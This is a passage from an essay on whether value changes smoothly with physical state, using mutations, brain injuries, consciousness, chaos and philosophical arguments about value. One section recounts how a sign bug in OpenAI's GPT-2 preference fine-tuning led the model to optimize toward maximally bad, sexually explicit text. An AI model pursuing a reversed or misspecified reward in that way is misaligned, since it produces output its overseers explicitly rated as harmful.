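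Suppose the distance between two genomes is the number of letters at which they differ. Two different genomes are at least one letter apart, so, as with the identity metric, the Lipschitz constant K is finite but too large to be useful. If we count only years of life and take 80 as a normal lifespan, progeria shortens life by about 65 years, so K is at least 65 years per letter. Porubsky and colleagues found 5.95 million small variants in the one family they studied. For two relatives who differ at a million of those places, the Lipschitz bound on the difference in their lifespans is at least 65 million years.

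### How typical are such changes?

Everybody is born with new mutations. Porubsky and colleagues estimate between 98 and 206 per child, of which 74.5 on average are changes to a single letter. *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates* (Noyes, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 95, including 87.5 single-letter changes, in 73 children from families affected by autism. The autistic children had no more new mutations than their unaffected siblings. The two teams' totals differ partly because they covered different amounts of the most repetitive DNA, where mutations are frequent. If single-letter changes were usually disastrous, hardly anyone would be healthy.

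Biologists describe how mutations affect survival and reproduction with a distribution of fitness effects, which gives the proportion of new mutations that have each size of effect. *Evolution of Functional Genomic Diversity During a Bottleneck* (2025) uses a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.23 for harmful mutations in humans. With that shape, about 46% of the mutations do less than a tenth of the average harm and the worst 5% do about 41% of all the harm, so the average effect of a random change is a poor guide to the worst one.

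The size of the effects also depends on the species. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) estimates that the average protein-altering mutation reduces fitness by 1% in mice but by only 0.014% in fruit flies. Fitness is only a rough proxy for how well a life goes, since a painful disease that starts at 60 may barely affect how many children a person has.

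A deep mutational scan is another way to look for cliffs: researchers make the changes deliberately and measure the effects. In *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set out to replace every amino acid in many protein domains (parts of a protein that fold independently) with each of the 19 alternatives. They attached each domain to a fragment of an enzyme that cells need, so that cells grew more slowly if the altered domain was unstable and broke down. They measured 563,534 variants in 522 domains.

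They then looked at variants that doctors had already classified. Of the 621 that cause disease, 61% made the domain measurably less stable, including 48% that made it much less stable. But 40% of the 322 harmless variants also reduced stability, and 16% did so strongly. A large drop in a protein's stability therefore need not make a person ill. Many harmful variants leave the protein stable but damage something else, such as its ability to bind DNA.

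Missense variants are single-letter DNA changes that replace one amino acid with another. By 2023, human experts had confirmed the effects of only 0.1% of the 71 million possible missense variants, so researchers also rely on predictions. Google DeepMind (2023) used its model AlphaMissense to score all 71 million. It rated 57% as likely benign and 32% as likely pathogenic, and left the rest uncertain.

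Those shares apply to possible changes, but most actual mutations fall outside the DNA that codes for proteins. That DNA makes up only a little over 1% of the genome, so roughly one of a child's 75 or so new single-letter changes falls in it. If 70% of such coding changes alter an amino acid and 32% of those are "likely pathogenic", about one child in five has a new mutation with that label, though far fewer fall ill from one.

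Later work gives reasons to treat AlphaMissense's labels with care. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* (2026) reports that updated clinical guidance requires more extreme scores than the model's developers originally recommended. In *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* (2026), AlphaMissense rated only 9 of 15 known pathogenic variants of one receptor as likely pathogenic, and 4 as likely benign.

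Even a mutation with an established link to disease may not cause it in everyone who carries it. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* (2026) found no sign of extra pain among people in UK Biobank, a large health database, who had mutations in the channels that carry pain signals. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average, which may partly explain the result. But doctors also tend to discover such mutations in people who are already in pain, which makes the mutations look more dangerous than they are.

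A good predictor would be a step towards a better distance between genomes that gives dangerous letter changes more weight than harmless ones. The label "pathogenic" is not enough to set those weights. Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A probabilistic graphical model for estimating selection coefficient of nonsynonymous variants* that the label does not capture the size of a variant's effect on human fitness, which their model tries to estimate.

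### Why most changes do little

The genetic code has 64 codons but only 20 amino acids, so several codons often stand for the same one. The effect of a mutation therefore depends on which letter changes. In sickle-cell disease, the affected codon is normally GAG, which stands for glutamic acid. Changing the middle letter to T produces sickle haemoglobin. Changing the first letter to A produces haemoglobin C, which has lysine at the same position, and people who inherit one sickle gene and one haemoglobin C gene have a distinct form of the disease. Changing the last letter to A leaves the protein unchanged, because GAA also stands for glutamic acid.

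Proteins also have stability to spare. In the simplest model, a protein is either folded or unfolded, and the share of molecules that are folded at any moment is

1 / (1 + exp(−G/RT)),

where G is the protein's stability and RT, which depends on temperature, is about 0.62 kilocalories per mole in the human body. A protein with a stability of 5 is folded 99.97% of the time. A mutation that reduces this by 2 leaves it folded 99.2% of the time, and the cell will probably be fine. But if the stability was only 2 to begin with, the same mutation reduces the folded share from 96% to 50%. The curve is smooth, with a flat part and a steep part, and how much a mutation matters depends on where the protein already sits.

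A second copy of each gene, from the other parent, gives further protection. Carriers of one sickle-cell gene also make normal haemoglobin, so they have much milder symptoms than people with two. Geneticists describe this with a dominance coefficient, h. If two copies of a mutation reduce fitness by s, one copy reduces it by hs. *Evolution of Functional Genomic Diversity During a Bottleneck* cites human estimates of h between 0.05 and 0.25. At h = 0.1, a mutation that halves the fitness of someone with two copies reduces the fitness of someone with one copy by only 5%.

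None of these protections prevents progeria. The changed codon still codes for glycine, but the new letter disrupts splicing. The disease comes from the harmful protein this produces rather than from the lack of a useful one, so a healthy second copy of the gene does not help enough.

### A harder life or a less valuable one?

Treating these diseases as a fall in utility raises a long-disputed question about disability. Many disabled people, and some philosophers, think that disability can make a life harder without making it less valuable, and that much of the hardship comes from how other people behave. Critics reply that some conditions would be bad for a person even in a perfectly accommodating society.

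For these two diseases, the sides may disagree less than they seem to. Progeria leaves a child's intelligence intact, and a life with it can contain friendship and joy. Someone who rejects the idea that the child's life is less valuable can still wish that the child had lived past 14. And assigning a lower number to how things go doesn't imply that the child matters less than other children.

The dispute affects the size of the drop, and so the size of K. Someone who counts only years of life will get a different figure from someone who gives more weight to what the years contain. But anyone who denies that there is a drop in the progeria case would have to hold that several more decades of healthy life would add no value.

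### Close embryos and distant bodies

The two embryos differ in value only because of what happens later, and by then the bodies are no longer almost identical. So this case doesn't show that value jumps between two almost identical states.

Sickle-cell disease begins with two changed DNA letters in a fertilized egg, and cells copy them each time they divide. An adult has roughly 25 trillion red blood cells, each with about 270 million haemoglobin molecules, or about 7 × 10²¹ molecules in total. In a patient, most of these contain the altered chain. The patient's blood also flows differently, and the spleen and other organs may be scarred.

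How far apart this puts two adults still depends on how distance is measured. Replacing glutamic acid with valine changes only a few atoms in each chain, so if distance were the share of atoms of a different kind, the altered haemoglobin would make the two adults differ by less than one atom in 100,000. The difference is much larger if distance also includes where the atoms are and whether they are moving through a blood vessel or stuck in it.

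Progeria shows even more clearly that a mutation can greatly change a child's future while barely affecting the present. Affected children usually have a normal height and weight at birth, and their growth slows markedly only from about the age of one. On the first day, life is about as good for a newborn with the mutation as for one without it. A coarse description that records only height and weight would be the same for both newborns, even though their life expectancies differ by decades.

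The mutation shows that future value can depend very steeply on the present state. Utility might also jump between nearby histories, but this case doesn't show that it does, because the two histories differ more and more as the years pass. If the distance between histories includes those later differences, their utilities could differ greatly even with a modest K.

### Sensitive dependence

Many physical systems magnify small differences in a similar way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the distance between two nearby states grows on average as

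d(t) ≈ d(0)·exp(λt),

where d(0) is the distance at the start, t is the time, and λ is the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent.

Suppose two versions of the Earth's atmosphere differ by a millionth of a degree, and the difference doubles every two days. Then λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. After 40 days, the difference has doubled 20 times and is about one degree. Measuring the starting temperature a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 20 days. The formula stops working once the difference is as large as differences in weather normally get.

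Suppose that utility depends only on the temperature on day 40, with K = 2 per degree. As a function of the temperature on day 0, the same utility has a K of about 2 million. The whole increase comes from the weather, and people's values are as smooth as before. Prediction errors can grow in the same way when someone uses a model for many steps in a row.

An embryo grows fairly predictably, so it is not chaotic in this sense. The altered letter spreads because cells copy it. But the number of copies grows exponentially at first, as a small difference does in a chaotic system. One cell becomes 35 trillion after about 45 doublings, and then growth levels off because the body is full-sized.

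### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Philosophers have used sensitive dependence to ask whether anyone can know which actions are best. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people know almost none of the consequences of their actions. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in present-day Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If an act is right only when its actual consequences are best, sparing her may have been terribly wrong.

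The example relies on actions that change who is born. Shiller notes that changing a few people in one generation changes, on average, at least twice as many in the next. If one changed child leads to two, then four, then eight, the number reaches eight billion in about 33 generations, or a little over 800 years at 25 years per generation.

Ordinary actions can start such a chain. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people on the street, who delay others in turn. One of the people delayed was going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilizes the egg. Everything the resulting child does is then partly a consequence of stopping to help.

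Greaves considers two reasons to ignore such effects and rejects both. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects fade like ripples on a pond, but Greaves answers that the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next. The second reason is that good and bad effects might cancel out, which she answers with the mathematics of random walks. If each effect is independently as likely to be +1 as −1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the total is about 80 on average, ignoring its sign, and has less than a 1% chance of being exactly zero. Helping the old lady may do one unit of good, but almost half the time the later effects will do enough harm to outweigh it.

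So Greaves thinks nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which action will actually turn out better. But helping the old lady might lead to a future tyrant, and so might walking past, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves argues that these possibilities therefore contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, which depends only on the foreseeable benefit. Averaging over the unknown later effects smooths them out, much as averaging smoothed the cliff for the owner with an imprecise thermostat.

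This reply depends on a principle of indifference, by which people give possibilities equal probability when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If someone takes a book from a shelf and you know nothing about its colour, the chance of red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour is a separate option. Greaves thinks the principle is safe in simple cases like the old lady. It does not help in what she calls complex cases, where there are reasons to expect large later effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Charity that saves lives is an example, because it may also change the size of future populations. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails, which would make the problem wider than Greaves believes.

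Shiller questions the earlier claim that small acts usually have large effects. The size of an effect depends on what is measured. Leaving out a coaster might eventually move billions of tons of dust without changing who governs any country. If some events are genuinely random, each act also leaves open a vast number of possible futures. Shiller argues that the futures open after one act will resemble those open after another, just as two large random samples from the same population resemble each other. Richard's mercy may have been necessary for Hitler himself to exist, but it may barely have changed the probability that somebody like him would.

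The argument is promising, but it depends on chance being part of the laws of nature rather than a reflection of our ignorance, and Shiller accepts that this is unsettled. It also concerns acts whose later effects have no particular direction, whereas the progeria mutation has a predictable effect on the child that remains after averaging over everything else that might happen. *Clues for consequentialists* similarly argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if the distant results of any single act are unknowable.

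### A reversed sign in a computer program

Small changes can have large effects in engineered systems too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a way that people would find positive and happy. People compared possible continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the language model's reward. The researchers also penalized the language model for moving too far from its original way of writing, so that it would not earn a high reward with nonsense.

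While reorganizing the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while seeking the lowest ratings. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

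The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only afterward. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

Reversing a sign barely changes a program's text and may physically alter only a few bits in a computer's memory. But it changes the goal about as much as possible, because every good continuation now counts as bad and every bad one as good. Training then turned the small difference in the code into a large difference in the model, one update at a time, much as growth does with a mutation. The harm was minor because this was an experiment, and training took long enough that somebody could have stopped it. The researchers suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line. Any of the people rating the text could then have stopped the training when they saw what the model was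 writing.

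## One missing part of a mind

The embryos in the progeria case have years in which to develop differently. A harder test of smoothness compares two beings at the same moment, one of which lacks a small part that the other has. Consciousness is the obvious part to remove, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind that makes discoveries nobody is there to enjoy. On many views, nothing can be good for a being that will never have another experience. If a small physical change can permanently end consciousness, then on those views it can remove nearly all the value of a life.

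A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. A groggy or confused person is conscious, because grogginess and confusion feel like something. A person in a coma doesn't wake or respond and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing.

### Small injuries that end consciousness

The brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, makes up less than 3% of the brain's weight. Cells in its upper part keep the rest of the brain awake. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, compared 47 people with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. In seven of the nine, the stroke had damaged both sides of the tegmentum, the region towards the back of the brainstem. Four of the nine had damage only in the pons, the brainstem's middle section, and the other five had it in both the upper pons and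 the midbrain above.

Another team compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused comas with 24 that had not. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, the comatose patients were significantly more likely to have damage in one small area of the tegmentum in the pons.

*Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke* covers a larger group of 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose. It concludes that damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, is necessary and sufficient for coma. Without that combination, even extensive damage to the cortex (the brain's outer layer) or the cerebellum (at the back of the head) did not cause a coma. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since Parvizi and Damasio found comas after damage to the pons alone. Damage to the thalamus alone doesn't seem to be enough. The University of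 Iowa (2018) described 33 people with strokes in the thalamus, and all four who were comatose or nearly so had damage that extended into the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Wakefulness seems to have backups rather than depend on a single vital cell, much as a carrier of one sickle-cell gene also has a healthy copy. Destroying just one type of arousal neuron in animals has only modest effects on wakefulness, whereas cutting through the brainstem has drastic ones. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* likewise attributes coma to combined injuries across a network.

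Injuries to the cortex follow a looser pattern. Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, studied 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Of these, 64 had not lost consciousness, 91 had lost it for less than a day, and 16 for longer. Larger wounds made loss of consciousness more likely, but no single site of damage predicted it. The study included only survivors, and none of their wounds reached the back of the brainstem, so it can't show how a bullet there compares with one in the cortex.

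### Living with half a brain

To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere, which is about two-fifths of the brain by weight. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined six adults who had the operation at ages from three months to 11 years. The patients scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension, where the average is 100, and between 72 and 95 for perceptual organization, which covers visual and spatial reasoning. In brain scans, regions that normally work together did so about as strongly as in other people. Connections between different networks were unusually strong, which may help the remaining hemisphere compensate.

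The researchers chose these six because they were doing well. *Determinants of functional outcome after pediatric hemispherotomy* gives a better idea of what is typical. It followed 455 children for an average of about five years after surgeons disconnected one hemisphere of the brain. By then, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak, but only 8% could deliberately grasp something with the affected hand. Many of these children already had serious brain disease, so the operation did not cause all of their difficulties.

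Children's brains adapt more easily than adults' do, but adults may also recover well after losing the use of a hemisphere. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after surgeons disconnected one hemisphere following a massive stroke. This shows that such a recovery is possible, but a single case can't show how common it is.

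Dorit Kliemann said in Medical Xpress' *Brain scans reveal how the human brain compensates* (2019) that some people can live with half a brain, yet a very small stroke, injury or tumour can be devastating.

### How small is a small injury?

Suppose the distance between two brains is the volume of tissue that one has and the other lacks. If destroying 2 cubic centimetres of brainstem permanently ends consciousness, and this lowers utility by 100 units, then the Lipschitz constant K is at least 50 units per cubic centimetre. A cerebral hemisphere is roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so the Lipschitz bound allows its removal to lower utility by 25,000 units, which is 250 times the most that could be lost. Volume, like the number of changed letters in a genome, is a poor measure of distance because it ignores what the changed part does.

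Even the brainstem injury comes with a large difference in the full physical state. Two cubic centimetres of brainstem contain millions of neurons, and the difference between the two brains soon extends far beyond the injury. A cortex that receives no input from below produces slow waves like those of sleep. By the time one person is in a coma and the other is awake, billions of cells in their brains are behaving differently. The effects of a mutation spread in a similar way, but over years instead of seconds or minutes. Lesions therefore show that value can depend very steeply on anatomy, but not that two people whose brains are almost identical in both structure and activity can differ greatly in value.

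### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Thought experiments can give us pairs of beings that are much more alike. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the person's behaviour never changes. The last being in the series is a robot with the same functional organization as the original person.

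If the robot has no experiences, consciousness must have disappeared somewhere along the series, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron wiped out an entire field of vivid experience, which Chalmers finds implausible. If it faded, somebody in the middle of the series could be watching a basketball game and seeing only a faint pink where the shirts used to look bright red. This person would still say, and apparently believe, that the shirts were bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person whose mind works normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the robot is conscious too.

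The chips guarantee the same reports whether or not experience fades, so one could object that the reports are no evidence that it hasn't. But Chalmers's argument also depends on how strange it would be for a healthy mind to be systematically mistaken about itself, and people disagree about that. Someone who already doubts that silicon can support experience may find such a mistake easier to accept than a conscious robot.

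If Chalmers is right, replacing neurons with chips doesn't change experience, however much of the brain's matter changes. A good distance measure for this purpose would then put the person and the robot at or near distance zero.

Removing neurons without replacing them also removes memories, beliefs and abilities, so a person whose experience fades need not go on believing that it is vivid. Chalmers' objection to fading therefore doesn't apply here, and experience may well fade as the neurons disappear.

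### Dividing the loss among the steps

Suppose that a series of n removals takes a being from utility u₀ to utility uₙ, for a total loss of Δ. The total is the sum of the losses at each step:

Δ = (u₀ − u₁) + (u₁ − u₂) + … + (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ).

If every step lost less than Δ/n, the total would be less than Δ. At least one step must therefore lose Δ/n or more.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If removing all of them one by one destroys 100 units of value, then at least one removal must destroy at least 100/86 billion, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ units. If the value at stake is 80 years of conscious life, or about 2.5 billion seconds, the average loss is about 0.03 seconds per neuron. The argument proves that removing some neuron makes a difference, but the difference may be that small.

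At the other extreme is a sharp boundary where all the value disappears at once. One removal then costs the full 80 years, and every other removal costs nothing. If distance is the number of neurons removed, the largest loss at any one step is the Lipschitz constant along the series:

| How the 100 units disappear | K, in units per neuron |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all 86 billion neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
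| Evenly over 860 million neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All at one neuron | 100 |

The order of removal also matters, because ending consciousness in fewer steps gives a stronger conclusion. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and strokes there don't seem to end consciousness alone. Only about 0.7 billion are outside both the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex. If removing just those ends consciousness, as brainstem injuries suggest it would, some step must lower the value by at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ units, over a hundred times the first figure. If an injury that destroys ten million neurons is enough, some step must lower it by at least 10⁻⁵. These bounds are still far below 100.

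### Can a being be borderline conscious?

Knowing whether consciousness has borderline cases, in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent, would help us decide between a gradual loss and a sudden one. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness, when it’s neither determinately true nor determinately false* that it does. Baldness also has borderline cases. A man with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even to someone who has counted every hair.

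Schwitzgebel sees only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or consciousness is vague. He thinks anyone with a broadly naturalistic view of consciousness should choose the last.

The usual objection is that nobody can imagine a borderline case of consciousness. Anyone who tries ends up imagining some experience, and even a very dim experience is definitely an experience. In an earlier essay, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel answers that the demand to imagine such a case is paradoxical, because people would have to imagine a definite experience of a state that, by hypothesis, involves no definite experience.

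The philosopher Michael Tye thinks that people can't conceive of borderline cases of consciousness because consciousness is sharp. He recognizes that this sharpness makes it hard to identify consciousness with anything physical. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* illustrates the difficulty with a proposal that consciousness consists of neural oscillations at around 40 cycles per second. Infinitely many exact frequencies near 40 are equally good candidates, but they can't all be identical with consciousness.

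In his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye tries to avoid the problem by attributing a simple kind of consciousness to the most basic particles, so that no line separates matter with it from matter without it. A larger system such as a person inherits this consciousness only if it has internal states that are "poised" to guide action and thought, which rocks lack. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that whether a state is poised can also be vague, as Tye admits, so an arbitrary line reappears between people and rocks.

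The same reviewer compared consciousness with life. Many people in the nineteenth century would have said that a thing either has the vital force or lacks it, but biologists now describe viruses as borderline. Tye rejects the comparison because he thinks a similar change of view about consciousness would mean that experience had never existed, which is absurd. The reviewer replied that the change might only mean that people had wrongly associated experience with an extra, non-physical ingredient. The reply seems right, and if consciousness depends on the activity of neurons, borderline cases are hard to avoid.

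### What scientific theories imply

The leading scientific theories mostly suggest that consciousness has borderline cases, because the processes they describe come in degrees. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Supporters call this sudden spread of activity "ignition". But *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* points out that information could reach only some of these processes, so there might be half-ignitions that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. Even if ignition in human brains is usually all-or-nothing, it takes time and involves many neurons, so brain activity rises steeply but continuously.

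Theories that identify consciousness with feedback loops between brain regions have a similar implication, since loops can be stronger or weaker. Integrated information theory is a less clear case. It measures how far a system's parts work as a unified whole, and its supporters usually say that a suitable system is conscious if this measure is above zero. Consciousness then has an exact threshold, but a system just above it would have almost no consciousness.

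Surgery may already have produced borderline cases. When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere, they often leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports recordings from ten awake children. The connected hemisphere showed normal waking activity, but the isolated one produced slow waves typical of deep sleep. However, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* found that the isolated hemispheres of 26 people kept a pattern of activity that the paper describes as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The slow waves are fairly good evidence against ordinary waking experience, but an isolated hemisphere can't report anything. Nobody can yet tell whether the question of its consciousness has an unknown answer or no definite answer.

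### A sharp boundary need not be a cliff

A sharp boundary in consciousness would not by itself make value jump. A lamp on a dimmer switch starts to give off light at an exact point, but the room does not suddenly become bright there. If the value of experience depends on how rich it is, the first conscious being in a series might have a life only slightly more valuable than that of the last unconscious one, and K could be small. Value would jump only if even the simplest experience were worth a great deal. Someone who thinks that all conscious beings matter equally, however simple their experience, may believe that it is.

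Vagueness doesn't guarantee smoothness either. If there is no fact about whether a being is conscious, there may be no fact about how much utility its state has. One response is to consider every acceptable precise line between conscious and unconscious beings. If consciousness is worth 100 units and its richness makes no difference, each line makes utility jump by 100 at one neuron, so K is always 100.

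Averaging over the lines gives a smoother function. If a billion places for the line are equally acceptable, the average utility falls by 10⁻⁷ units at each. The same calculation applies to someone who thinks there is a real boundary but has no idea which of the billion places it is in. Like the owner of the imprecise thermostat, she has a smooth expected utility even though the actual utility has a cliff.

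### When enough of one good beats any amount of another

Philosophers of value have a similar argument about steps, but it concerns trade-offs between quantity and quality. Derek Parfit compared a century of ecstasy with an eternal life barely worth living, in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought the century would be better for him, however long the other life lasted.

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call e strongly superior to e′ exactly when a single e is better than any number of e′-objects. They call e weakly superior to e′ exactly when there is a number m such that m e-objects together are better than any number of e′-objects. For example, a day of ecstasy is weakly superior to a day of muzak if enough days of ecstasy are better than any number of days of muzak, even if one day of ecstasy is not.

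They assume that any two objects are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that more objects of the same type are always better than fewer. They then prove that if the first object in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, some object in the series is weakly superior to the next one. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, so the result also holds if the first object is strongly superior to the last.

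Three items, A, B and C, are enough for the proof. Suppose A is weakly superior to C but not to B. Then some number of As, say ten, is better than any number of Cs. Since A is not weakly superior to B, some number of Bs, say 50, is at least as good as ten As. Those 50 Bs are then better than any number of Cs, so B is weakly superior to C. In a longer series, the same reasoning applies to each item in turn until it reaches two neighbours, the first weakly superior to the second.

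Suppose the items are days in the lives of beings, each with one neuron fewer than the last. If enough days of full human experience are better than any number of days of the faintest experience, then for some neuron, enough days with it are better than any number of days without it. The loss of that one neuron seems to be a cliff in value.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that it doesn't have to be one. In their example, three items have values of 5, 3 and 2, and each further item of the same type adds half as much as the one before:

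| Item | Value of one | Value of two | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One first item is worth more than any number of third items, so it is strongly superior to them. No item is strongly superior to the next, because enough second items are worth more than one first item (5), and enough third items are worth more than one second item (3). Each item is only weakly superior to the next. For example, two first items are worth 7.5, which no number of second items can reach.

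The differences can be much smaller. Suppose a day with a particular neuron is worth 5, a day without it is worth a billionth of a unit less, and each further day again adds half as much as the day before. Then 33 days with the neuron are worth more than any number of days without it. Weak superiority between neighbours is therefore compatible with a K of a billionth of a unit per neuron for the value of a single day. The superiority comes from the way days add up, so it doesn't show how steeply the value of one day changes.

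This relies on extra days adding less and less. Suppose instead that replacing any part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, a condition called Independence. If ten of the second item in a series are always at least as good as one of the first, and ten of the third are always at least as good as one of the second, then 100 of the third are at least as good as one of the first. The same multiplication works for any finite series. So if the first item is strongly superior to the last, some item must be strongly superior to the next one. If values add up, no finite ratio between neighbours can produce this, so one neuron would have to make an infinite difference, which no finite K could bound.

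The same argument applies to bad things. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses it to defend the view that some suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The objection it answers is that anyone who holds this view must find a single step at which suffering becomes that bad.

### Ways out of the series

Treating the weakly superior step as vague can make it less troubling. Perhaps some neuron marks the change, but there is no fact about which, just as no single hair separates bald people from everyone else. This explains why nobody can find the step, but it doesn't make the step smaller. Every precise way of drawing the line still includes a step, and we have to work out K separately for each.

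Some lives may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The proof then fails, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result for a weaker relation. An item is minimally superior to another if, for some number m, no number of the second is better than m of the first. If the first item in a series is minimally superior to the last, some item is minimally superior to its neighbour. There is also a puzzle about where incomparability begins. *Value Relations* (2008) discusses Ruth Chang's argument that a small improvement in a single respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable. If some pairs are incomparable, no single utility function can represent all the comparisons. A cautious person could use several functions, one for each acceptable way of settling the incomparable pairs, and rely only on the largest K among them.

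Finally, one can deny that the first item is superior at all. Enough days of muzak and potatoes would then be at least as good as the century of ecstasy, which Parfit found very hard to believe. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this answer may suit some goods better than others. Superiority among pleasures looks doubtful, because it is hard to accept that enough pleasures of one intensity could be better than any number of only slightly weaker ones. Superiority may be more plausible for goods such as achievement or understanding.

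If values add up, denying superiority removes the need for an infinite jump, but large finite jumps are still possible. Suppose a day with one particular neuron is worth 5 and a day without it is worth 0.001. Then 5,000 of the poorer days are worth as much as one better day, so neither kind of day is superior to the other. K is still almost 5 units per neuron, about five billion times as large as in the example where 33 days were enough.

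## Distances that physics supplies

Each case so far had an obvious measure of distance: degrees for a house, letters for a genome, and volume or neurons for a brain. Physics has more general distances, which apply to any two states of the same system. If human utility were smooth in one of them, nobody would need a separate measure for each kind of harm.

### Two trivial answers

The identity metric, also called the discrete metric, puts every two distinct states at distance 1. Every bounded utility function is Lipschitz under this metric, even if it changes sharply between physically similar states. An unbounded utility function is not, because for any K some two states differ in utility by more than K. Under the pseudometric that puts all states at distance zero, only constant utility functions are Lipschitz.

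Some distance that works is easy to find, so a useful one has to pass three stricter tests. People must be able to define it without first knowing which states are good. K times an error they can achieve in practice must be less than what is at stake. Changes that make no difference to anyone must not count as enormous distances.

The requirement about harmless changes matters because, as with genomes and brains, the most harmful small change determines K for every other change. No practical model of a room tracks its air molecules. If their positions count towards the distance, the model is always far from the truth, even when it is right about everything people care about.

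The discrete metric can be defined without any knowledge of values, but it fails the other tests. If the model's prediction misplaces a single air molecule, it is at distance 1 from the actual world, and the bound then allows a loss as large as the entire range of utility.

### A vase of air and a letter of DNA

The most familiar physical distance compares the positions of particles. If particle i is at xᵢ in one state and yᵢ in the other, the Euclidean distance between the states is

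d = √(|x₁ − y₁|² + |x₂ − y₂|² + …).

About 10²² air molecules fit in 0.4 litres, the volume of a tall, narrow vase. Suppose the air circulates until each molecule is 10 centimetres from where it started. The distance between the two states is then

√(10²² × (0.1 m)²) = 10¹⁰ m,

or about 26 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Nobody would notice the difference.

Now consider the progeria mutation, which replaces a C with a T in the DNA of a fertilized egg. The chemical base that gives the letter T its name has 15 atoms. If the change amounts to moving 15 atoms by a nanometre each, the distance is

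√(15 × (10⁻⁹ m)²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹ m.

The mutation shortens life by about 65 years, so K must be at least 65 years divided by 4 × 10⁻⁹ metres, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ years per metre. With that K, the bound allows the circulating air to change somebody's lifespan by 1.6 × 10²⁰ years. Limiting the effect of the air to one year would require a K of 10⁻¹⁰ years per metre, but then the mutation could shorten a life by at most 13 trillionths of a second, far less than the actual 65 years.

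Combining the movements in another way does not help much:

| Distance | Air | DNA letter | Change in lifespan the bound allows for the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all movements | 10²¹ m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ m | 4 × 10³⁰ years |
| Euclidean | 10¹⁰ m | 4 × 10⁻⁹ m | 1.6 × 10²⁰ years |
| Largest single movement | 0.1 m | 10⁻⁹ m | 6.5 × 10⁹ years |

The last column is always 65 years multiplied by the ratio of the two distances. Changing the units, or dividing every distance by the total number of particles, leaves it the same.

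### Interchangeable molecules

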